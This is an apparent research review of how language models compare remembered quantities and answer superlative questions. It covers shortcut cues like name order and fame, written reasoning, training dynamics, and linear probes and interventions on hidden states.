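If models don't use the figures they have learned, they may rely on shortcuts such as fame. Shortcuts are hard to detect in ordinary questions because they often give the right answer. Among the pairs of countries, the more famous one (judged by page views) had more people 68% of the time, so a model that always chose it would beat chance without using any population figures. The rate was 56% for mountains but only 24% for chemical elements, because light elements such as carbon are better known than heavy ones.

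Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of questions. They sorted every question by whether each of these four things pointed to the right answer:

- the order of the names
- their fame
- word association
- the model's own figures

Word association was measured with older word vectors, by checking whether a name was closer to words such as "highest" and "tallest" than to "lowest" and "smallest". By this measure, Mount Scenery (887 m) is more strongly associated with height than Half Dome (2,693 m).

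Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, and the researchers kept the same number of questions from each. Every feature then points to the right answer exactly half the time, and none of them predicts any other. They measured the effect of each feature with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

If a model is right 80% of the time when the higher mountain comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, the risk ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means order has no effect.

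| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest shortcut cue in every model |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own figures | Around 1.5 for the largest models |

For most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than the model's own figures.

The researchers warn against comparing these ratios across models, because the same improvement gives a smaller ratio when a model is already accurate. A rise from 40% to 50% gives 1.25, while a rise from 80% to 90% gives about 1.13. Some balanced sets are also very small, such as Qwen3-32B's, which had only 90 of the original 4,704 questions about countries. Because the model's own figures are wrong in half of the balanced questions, the ratios show which cues affect the answers, but not how often they cause mistakes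 in ordinary use.

A question such as "What is the highest mountain of the US?" doesn't name any candidates, so order of mention can't affect the answer, but fame and word association can. Word association may be stronger here than in Lehmann and colleagues' test, because "Denali" appears next to "highest" in many texts, while most of the items in their test aren't record holders.

### Figures or cues?

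To find out how much the cues explain together, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict each direct answer from the order of the names, their fame and their word associations. Its average accuracy was between 59% and 70%, depending on the language model. For the smallest language models, the statistical model predicted the direct answers better than the language models' own figures did.

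They then sorted the answers into four cases:

| The direct answer matches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The figures but not the cues | The model used its figures |
| Both | Either one |
| The cues but not the figures | The model used a shortcut |
| Neither | Noise, or a cue that nobody measured |

If the figures point to Saint Elias and the cues point to Rainier, the answer "Saint Elias" goes in the first row and "Rainier" goes in the third.

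Few answers matched neither the figures nor the cues. Llama 3 1B and OLMo2-1B gave more answers that matched only the cues than answers that matched only the figures, while the larger models did the opposite. Answers that matched only the figures were usually right, and much more accurate than those that matched only the cues.

When an answer matched both the figures and the cues, Lehmann and colleagues swapped the two names and asked again. Many of the smaller models' answers changed with the order, especially those of OLMo2-7B. In larger models such as OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about 30% of these answers now matched the figures but not the cues, while roughly half still matched both and so remained ambiguous.

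The larger models tended to follow their figures when those figures were reliable. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two figures was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the answer matched only the figures than when it matched only the cues. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this difference was about 0.04 standard deviations. When the larger models followed their figures, those figures also tended to be more accurate and to vary less between wordings.

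Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as larger models choosing strategically between their knowledge and shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a model always adds evidence from its figures to evidence from the cues, and a large difference in height outweighs the cues. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for quantities stated in the prompt. For example, 900 m has the larger number but 2 km has the larger unit, so the two cues conflict. Qwen3-4B was less accurate when the two quantities were nearly equal, which would fit a weighted combination of cues. Lehmann and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

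### Can a model know the order without the figures?

A model could also learn that one thing ranks above another without learning a figure for either. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested this with political parties in Japan and South Korea. Their answer key came from a project that measures how much of each party's manifesto is about each issue.

Researchers asked seven models superlative questions about which of a country's four main parties put the most emphasis on an issue, such as environmental protection. The models were right 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have been right at most 22.2% of the time. But when the models had to place a single party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time. Always answering "not a stated priority" would have scored 37.9%.

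Accuracy on the scale rose to 95.6% when the prompt contained the correct labels, and the researchers conclude that the models did not know the levels. But the models may have had a fair idea of each manifesto without knowing where the researchers drew the line between "minor" and "moderate", since the correct labels would have helped in that case too.

The models' placements still contained information about the parties' order. In the 36 cases where the placements put one party on top, that party was the right one 52.8% of the time, while direct answers to the same questions were right 60.0% of the time. Unlike in Lehmann and colleagues' test, the answers implied by the placements were no more accurate than the direct ones. This is probably because texts often compare parties but rarely give a number for their emphasis on welfare, whereas mountains have published heights.

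### Does written reasoning solve the problem?

A model that writes down both heights before answering only has to compare the two numbers. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with three Qwen3 models, allowing each up to 1,024 tokens of output. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. The effects of order, fame and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a decisive effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

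Consistency stayed well below 100%. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that models often seemed to settle on an answer first, then give figures that supported it. Some responses gave no reasoning or relied on heuristic arguments.

In other cases, the figures in the reasoning differed from the ones the model gave when asked for them separately. One question asked Qwen3-32B which of Mount Davis and Grand Colombier is lower:

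| Source | Mount Davis | Grand Colombier |
|---|---|---|
| True height | 979 m | 1,534 m |
| Model's answer when asked for the height | 2,160 m | 1,686 m |
| Height in its written reasoning | 1,482 m | 1,547 m |

The model correctly answered "Mount Davis", which agrees with the heights in its reasoning but not with the heights it gave earlier. This counts as a contradiction in the internal consistency score, so the score understates how often a model's answer fits the figures it has just written. Those figures may still be a justification for the answer rather than its cause.

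### From pairs to superlatives

A superlative can involve many more comparisons than a two-way question. Suppose a model looks for the most populous US state by comparing pairs of states, and each comparison has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. If California has to beat each of the other 49 states, the chance that the model gets the right answer is:

0.95^49 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

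To name California 90% of the time, it would need to be right in about 99.8% of the comparisons.

Models clearly do much better than 8% on this question, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. One is that California has to face every other state. Other ways of finding the top item need fewer comparisons:

| Method | Comparisons California must win | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with every other state | 49 | 8% |
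| Go through the states in random order, keeping the larger each time | 1 to 49 | 35% on average |
| Hold a knockout tournament | At most 6 | About 74% |
| Compare it only with Texas, Florida and New York | 3 | 86% |

Some comparisons are harder for language models than others. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested models on familiar orderings, such as countries by population. Accuracy was higher when the two items were further apart in rank. But when the order was new and the prompt gave it only as a chain of neighbouring pairs, accuracy fell with distance, because more steps separated the items. Of the 18 models in this analysis, 15 showed both patterns, and so did the 40 people in a related experiment.

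California is far ahead of most states, so most of its 49 comparisons should be easier than a typical pair. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models judged which of two school texts was easier to read, and their judgments were inconsistent mostly on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B was indecisive on almost all of the close pairs, but its other judgments were enough to produce a ranking about as good as those of much more consistent models. Close pairs matter more for a superlative than for a whole ranking, because a mistake between the top two items makes the answer wrong.

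Adding more items to a list doesn't necessarily make the average comparison easier. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that language models' rate of inconsistency seemed to stay roughly constant as the list grew, whereas the rate falls in a standard mathematical model with evenly spaced items.

The third assumption, independence, fails if the model has one figure for each state. If its figure for California is too low, it may rank several states above California at once, and if the figure is right, it should rank California above them all. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 50 evenly spaced items, and each figure has a normally distributed error just large enough that 95% of all pairs come out in the right order. The largest item then has the highest figure about 40% of the time.

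If a model compares 95% of pairs correctly but almost always answers superlative questions correctly, it probably isn't comparing every pair. It may have stored the answer, considered only a short list, or compared many candidates at once. A stored answer seems most likely for the most populous US state, because so many texts name it.

A researcher could rule out stored answers by choosing 50 stadiums at random and asking a model which has the most seats, without giving their capacities. No text is likely to contain the answer for that particular set. The prompt would have to list the names, so the researcher should repeat the question with the names in different orders to control for the effect of order.

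### What models learn during training

Experiments with small models trained on invented facts show why a model might have learned two figures without comparing them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could recall almost every birth date and 98% of university majors. They then trained the models further on questions about some of the people and tested them on the others.

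One task used an invented ranking of 100 majors by how "lucky" they were. After training on 50,000 people, a model that answered directly chose the person with the luckier major only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the baseline. A model that first wrote down both majors scored 99.6%, so the ranking was easy to learn, but using two recalled facts without writing them down was difficult. Comparing birth months was easier, with direct answers reaching about 86% accuracy, but only after the same large amount of training.

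GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could give their birth dates 99% of the time, but when it compared the dates directly, it was right 71.1% of the time for celebrities born from 1900 to 1950 and 52.3% for those born from 1900 to 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference between the two groups comes from the amount of training data. But dates within a decade are also closer together, which makes them harder to compare.

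Earlier researchers had concluded that larger models might not solve the problem. Wang, Yue and colleagues soon found, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), that a small transformer could learn to compare facts directly if it trained for long enough. They trained it on 1,000 invented things, each with 20 attributes, and on many example comparisons. The model first memorised its training examples. Much later, it began to answer new questions correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

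The model could even correctly compare things that had never appeared in a training comparison. It did not generalize as well on composition, where the answer to one question is needed to form the next. For example, finding the birth year of Barack's wife requires first identifying her as Michelle. After 2 million training steps, the model still couldn't combine facts that had appeared only separately in training.

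Interventions on hidden states suggested why comparison was easier than composition. To compare two things, the model looked up both values at the same time in its lower layers, then compared them in its upper layers. For composition, it had to look up the second fact in the upper layers, but it had stored there only the facts that its training examples used as a second step. "Which is higher, Denali or Mount Foraker?" resembles the easier task because the model can look up both heights in parallel. "What is the highest mountain of the country where Einstein was born?" requires composition because the model has to identify the country before it can look up the mountain.

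In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out the values of some things and gave the model only comparisons between these and things whose values were in its training data. The model answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly and had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that, on familiar kinds of data, a model followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. The extra training mainly connected memorised facts to that path. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models such as Llama 3 8B failed to combine two newly learned invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Models may therefore have less trouble with well-known mountains than their failures with invented facts suggest.

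In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models' comparisons change during training. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and measured how well three things predicted the models' answers: how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, the order of the names, and the true values. They usually found three phases. The models first favoured the more common name, then the name in a particular position in the prompt, and finally the right answer.

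To find the causes, they trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with example comparisons. When the comparisons made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never got past the preference for position. At 0.1%, all three phases appeared. At 1%, the models went straight from favouring common names to answering correctly. When the researchers chose text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for common names became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner.

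The larger OLMo-2 models, trained without these added examples, mostly went through the phases in the same sequence. On country area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never reached the final phase. The 13-billion version reached it after about 1 trillion word-pieces of training, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. This fits Lehmann and colleagues' finding that OLMo2-7B was especially sensitive to order.

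Chan and colleagues measured whether the true values predicted a model's answers. The true values would also predict the answers if the model had memorised which countries are large, so the final phase doesn't prove that a model compares areas.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated Lehmann and colleagues' test on the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from other tasks in which a model has to use facts it knows.

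*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrapQA, whose main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out, and the model has to choose between the two names. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. The researchers also asked the model separately about the facts needed to rule out one scientist and accept the other.

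| Model | Thinking setting | Errors on all questions | Errors when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% |
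| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% |

Models made fewer errors when they knew both facts, but they still made some. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings had no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

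Fame misled models in Lehmann and colleagues' test, but it didn't seem to in TrapQA. GPT-5.2 on the high setting made errors on 8.20% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 13.52% of the others. These results may be compatible. Models probably know more about famous people, which makes a famous wrong answer easier to rule out, and TrapQA doesn't balance this knowledge against fame the way Lehmann and colleagues' questions do.

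TrapQA involves no figures, but its use of a fact to rule out a scientist is somewhat like the use of "of the US" to rule out Everest. A model might know that Everest is in Asia and still answer "Everest" because it strongly associates Everest with "highest mountain".

Chains of facts are harder for models that answer without written reasoning. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and included only those for which a model knew each fact. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, got 37 to 64% of the two-fact questions right from memory and 100% right when the facts were in the prompt. Smaller models can do poorly even then. A later study in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), put three birth years in the prompt, along with statements that other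 people were born in the same years. When asked for one of those other people's birth years, models with 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing.

Commercial models have improved quickly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning, compared with 31% and 7% for the older Claude Opus 4.

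An informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra includes superlatives with qualifiers. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, one group of questions starts with a city, asks which inventor its airport is named after, and ends with the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
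|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning. Astra could therefore often use the answer to a superlative as one step in a longer chain. Each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so the results may not apply to other superlatives, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Astra may also have memorized that Belgrade is the last capital on the Danube, rather than comparing the capitals' positions.

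The post suggests that Astra may do better because it passes information through some of its layers more than once, giving it several chances to look up a fact. Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of design in 2024, after finding that their transformer couldn't reach some of its stored facts in time for the second step.

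## Are heights, dates and populations stored in order inside the model?

To work out the highest mountain of the US by comparison, a model needs an internal representation that orders mountains by height. Its answers alone can't show whether it has one, because it could have memorised 6,190 m for Denali and 4,421 m for Mount Whitney separately, without representing the first as greater than the second. Researchers therefore train probes on the model's hidden states and look for a scale along which the items are ordered.

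### How a linear probe works

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, began the line of experiments closest to this question. They studied birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes, mainly in Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters. For each property, the method works like this:

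1. Choose 1,000 well-known people or places that have the property.
2. Ask the model about each one, for example "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and record its answer.
3. Save the hidden state at the last word-piece of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. In Llama 2 13B, this is a list of 5,120 numbers.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the model's answers from the hidden states.
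5. Test the regression on names left out of the fitting.

A linear probe predicts the answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state:

predicted year = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b

An ordinary regression with 5,120 weights and only 1,000 names can match almost any set of answers exactly, even random ones, so only its predictions for new names are informative. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, which restricts the probe to a few directions. Each direction is a fixed weighting of the 5,120 numbers, chosen to vary as closely as possible with the answers. When they shuffled the answers among the names and fitted the probe again, it failed to predict anything.

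The usual score for such a probe is R², which compares its errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared errors, added up) / (squared errors from guessing the average, added up)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0. For example, the average height of Denali, Mount Foraker (5,304 m) and Mount Whitney is 5,305 m. A probe that is off by 300 m on each mountain has an R² of about 0.83, and one that is off by 600 m on each has an R² of about 0.31.

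Five of the six properties had an R² of at least 0.79. Birth year reached 0.91 with only seven directions. Elevation reached just 0.43.

The elevation result matters most for "the highest mountain", but it doesn't apply directly because the elevations were for places such as the Italian town of Sondrio, at 360 m. Texts seldom mention a town's elevation, while an article about a mountain often gives its height among the first facts. The probe also had to predict the model's own answers rather than the true elevations, and if many of those answers were guesses, there may have been little to predict. A probe for mountains alone might therefore do better, or it might do worse because it would lose the easy contrast between lowland and mountain towns.

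R² can be translated into something closer to a comparison. If the true values and the probe's errors both follow a bell curve, R² determines how often the probe puts two random items in the right order:

| R² | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.43 (elevation) | 73% |
| 0.79 | 85% |
| 0.91 (birth year) | 90% |

This rough calculation suggests that even the birth-year probe is too coarse for many superlatives, because estimates that put 95% of pairs in the right order can still often miss the top item in a long list. The model may hold more precise information than a linear probe can extract.

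### What a good score can hide

A probe with many weights might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes to predict those labels. A probe can only do this control task by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

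| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe could have got its score largely by memorising. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

Control tasks also have problems. The random task gives *love* the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such tasks can become trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe scored 74% on random labels. That score would make the probe look the least selective, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite.

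The control task also needs adapting for mountains. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and use it again in the test. If each mountain appears only once, no probe can predict a random height for a new mountain. Shuffling the heights would reveal a mistake in the procedure, but not whether the probe gets height from some other property, such as the mountain's country. A better control would give each country a random number and label every mountain with its country's number. If the probe predicted these labels for new mountains about as well as it predicted heights, its score for height could come from recognising which country each mountain is in.

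In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Llama 2 models for the latitude and longitude of places and for the dates of people, works and headlines. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes for location had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the US and 0.36 for New York City. But Gurnee and Tegmark raised the concern that a probe could get a high score on the world map by detecting which country a place is in and predicting the centre of that country. The model would then represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its own training data.

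Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out of training. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark count this as weak evidence that the model has a map, since the model could still have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

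Order can also come from word association. Heinzerling and Inui cite work from 2015 in which probes ranked countries and other places well using older word vectors, which depend only on the words that tend to appear near a name. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses such vectors as a baseline for space and time probes. A height probe needs the same baseline, because if word vectors order mountains as well as a model's hidden states do, the order may reflect words such as "glacier" and "expedition" in the surrounding text.

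### Changing the stored figure

Even a probe that passes these checks may find information that the model never uses. To test for use, Heinzerling and Inui changed the hidden states. They added a multiple of one birth-year direction to the hidden states around a person's name, across five neighbouring layers, and asked the model for the birth year. This is what happened with the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, along the fifth direction that the method had found:

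| Strength of the change | Birth year the model gave |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 2012 |

The answers changed in the right order but in uneven steps, and populations changed even more erratically. The model initially put the population of Zittau, a German town, at 40,000. Pushing the model's hidden state upwards produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which match past populations of China and the world. Pushing it downwards produced 25,000 and then 12,000.

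For each property, the researchers tested 100 new people or places and measured whether a stronger push reliably gave a larger answer. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together. It was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.88 for elevation. Elevation had the highest correlation even though its probe had the worst fit. This is possible because the probe has to predict each place's elevation, while the intervention only needs a direction that means "higher". A direction that meant "a larger number" would also give a high correlation.

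Some evidence supports such a general direction. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along one property's direction and asked about another property, the answers often changed too. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion version. Some of this effect is expected, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a shared scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question.

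A scale shared by different quantities, such as height and population, could be useful for superlatives, but it complicates experiments. If a researcher edits the model's representation of Mount Whitney to increase its height, and the model then names it as the highest US mountain, the edit may have increased Whitney's other quantities too. The researcher should check that the model's answers about Whitney's other figures, such as its latitude, stay the same.

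Other experiments also changed the dates that models gave. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalysed their data on the same model and found that dates lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Pushing hidden states along this curve sometimes moved the model's predicted release date for a work to within two years of a chosen year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 of the model's 32, fell sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20.

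Modell also found that a linear probe can separate many US states from one another, though the model had received only place names. So the hidden state for a mountain's name may already contain the information needed to apply "of the US".

An intervention can fail because the probe found the wrong direction, even if the model uses the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested birth years in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 because earlier work had already found a direction that changes the answer. If a new probe predicts birth years well but pushing along its direction does nothing, the probe must have picked the wrong direction. The paper reports that unregularised probes, which have no penalty for large weights, tend to pick such directions. A researcher who finds that pushing along a height direction never changes the model's answer about the highest mountain should therefore try several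 kinds of probe before concluding that the model doesn't use height.

### Comparing two remembered dates

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to compare two values instead of giving just one. The questions included "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?" and similar ones about years of death and latitudes. Probes with five directions, trained on the hidden states for the two names, had an R² above 0.8 for all three properties.

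The researchers then pushed the hidden state of the second name along the probe's first direction and counted how many yes-or-no answers flipped. For births and deaths, this flipped many more answers than pushing in a random direction. For latitude, the difference was much smaller. The push worked only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, its effect on birth questions peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect peaked around layers 3 and 12 and also ended around layer 16.

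One explanation for the cutoff is that, by the middle layers, attention has already copied the date from the name to later word-pieces, so changing the date at the name after that doesn't change the copies.

This is the closest evidence that models use an ordered scale when they compare remembered facts. It supports the first step of working out a superlative, but the measure has a weakness. If the question is whether A was born before B, moving B's birth to a later date should turn "no" into "yes" and leave "yes" unchanged. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted flips in either direction, so their score includes any right answers that the intervention made wrong. Comparing with random directions helps, but reporting the two kinds of flip separately would be more convincing.

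The study also provides little evidence about errors, because the researchers removed people and places whose figures the model got wrong, then removed the comparisons it got wrong. With the best wording, Llama 3 8B answered about 75% of the birth and death comparisons correctly and 56% of the latitude ones. The second step therefore discarded the cases that most need explaining, in which the model could give both figures but failed to compare them correctly.

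The filter also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose the model either knows which person was born first or flips a coin. If it gets 75% right, it knows half the answers and guesses another quarter correctly, so a third of the comparisons that passed the filter would be guesses. For latitude, the share would be nearly four fifths. This could explain the weak latitude result, which El-Shangiti and colleagues also link to the model's nearly random answers.

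A useful follow-up would examine the discarded questions. If the hidden states for the two names are in the right order but the answer is wrong, the failure comes after the model has recalled the dates. The researcher could then move the two dates further apart in the hidden states and see whether the model answers correctly.

### Comparing two written numbers

Another way to study comparison is to put the numbers in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but had trouble when the notations differed.

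The researchers trained linear probes on 8,000 such pairs. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted which number was larger. On 1,600 new pairs, they were right 93 to 99% of the time. The models themselves, after seeing one example in the prompt, were right only 50 to 70% of the time. The last two columns show the models' answers after further training on the same 8,000 pairs:

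| Model | Probe | Model's answer | After training | After training with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
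| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

In the last column, training rewarded the model both for answering correctly and for having hidden states from which the probe could read the comparison. This added 3.2 points on average, and Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. But one DeepSeek model gained 11 points, while Llama 2 gained almost nothing and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse.

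Llama 2 always picked the position that held the right answer in the example, and switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, so some of the original errors had little to do with numbers. More examples helped all the models, though the small ones were still close to chance when the two numbers were nearly equal. GPT-4.1, a commercial model, was right 94% of the time with one example.

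A probe trained to predict the size of ordinary decimal numbers did much worse on scientific notation (an R² of 0.56), and one trained on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34). A probe trained on both did very well, so the models encoded size in both notations, but they may not have put both on a single scale.

Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use what the probes found, because they never changed the hidden states while a model was answering. They also used a single prompt template and almost entirely artificial data, and could probe only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

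For superlatives, the main limit is that the prompt supplied all of these numbers, so the model didn't have to recall them. The study is evidence only about what the model does once it has the figures.

Two other studies did intervene on quantities in the prompt. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* swapped parts of hidden states between prompts that compare quantities with units. Swapping the part that tracked the difference between the numbers, or between the units, changed the models' choices more than swapping the part that tracked the full sizes of the two quantities. This suggests the models don't fully convert quantities such as 900 m and 2 km to one unit before comparing them.

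*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used prompts beginning "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000, which the model had to continue in the right tense. Swapping in a small part of the hidden state from a prompt with another year changed the tense to suit that year. The swap didn't work with phrases that don't name a year, such as "In summary", so the effect appears to be specific to years.

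### Why does the probe do better than the model?

The gap between probes and answers also appears in tasks that don't involve numbers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether models can classify the capabilities a request requires. Probes got all three labels right for 94% of requests, while the models got them right for 68% when asked. The probe was right and the model's answer wrong for 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true for 3.6%.

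When a probe and a model's answer disagree, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the right answer and fails to give it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied these disagreements in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On two of three datasets, the probe and the answer rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Most disagreements occurred when one of them had low confidence. Each was also better on some questions. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most mismatches to different prediction pathways, meaning that the probe and the model's output draw on partly different information.

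*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports something similar for mathematics. One probe predicted whether a problem could be solved, and another predicted whether the model would say it could be solved. The two probes used different directions in the hidden states. If superlatives work the same way, a model could have one direction that separates high mountains from low ones and another that determines which name it outputs.

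Information may also become available too late for the model to use. In Yuchi and colleagues' study, probes for scientific notation worked best near the top of the models, where few layers were left to turn the information into an answer. Models did better on the comparisons if probes on their first three layers were more accurate, though those probes were still poor. This is a correlation across seven models, but it fits the interventions on dates, which stopped working around the middle layers. If a height becomes readable at the word "Denali" only in the last few layers, the model may not be able to use it when processing the rest of the sentence.

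In other cases, the information is present in the model's output scores, even if its answers don't reflect it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether models recognise valid conclusions. A probe on a middle layer ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. A model could answer "yes" to every question, which would make its answers useless, but its scores would still separate the two cases if "yes" led "no" by a smaller margin whenever the right answer was "no".

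Similarly, a famous mountain such as Mount Rainier may score so high in any question about US mountains that it beats Mount Saint Elias, even if the word "highest" raises Saint Elias's score more. To check, a researcher could measure each name's score after a neutral request ("Name a mountain in the US") and subtract it from the name's score after the superlative question.

Finally, the probe may be making the comparison instead of the model. A linear probe can subtract, so if the model's activations at the end of the question encode the sizes of both numbers, the probe can find the larger one even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this for four of their seven models. When the two numbers were close, a probe trained to choose the larger one did much better than a probe trained to predict their ratio, which suggests that those models had made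 the comparison themselves.

But the probes also had 8,000 training examples, while the models had one. When the models got the same 8,000, the average gap shrank from 39 points to 5, and Llama 3.1 overtook its probe. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on their questions, its answers also beat the probe on two of the three datasets. So a large part of these gaps comes from the extra training that probes get. That training may have taught the models to make the comparison, or only to express one they were already making, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

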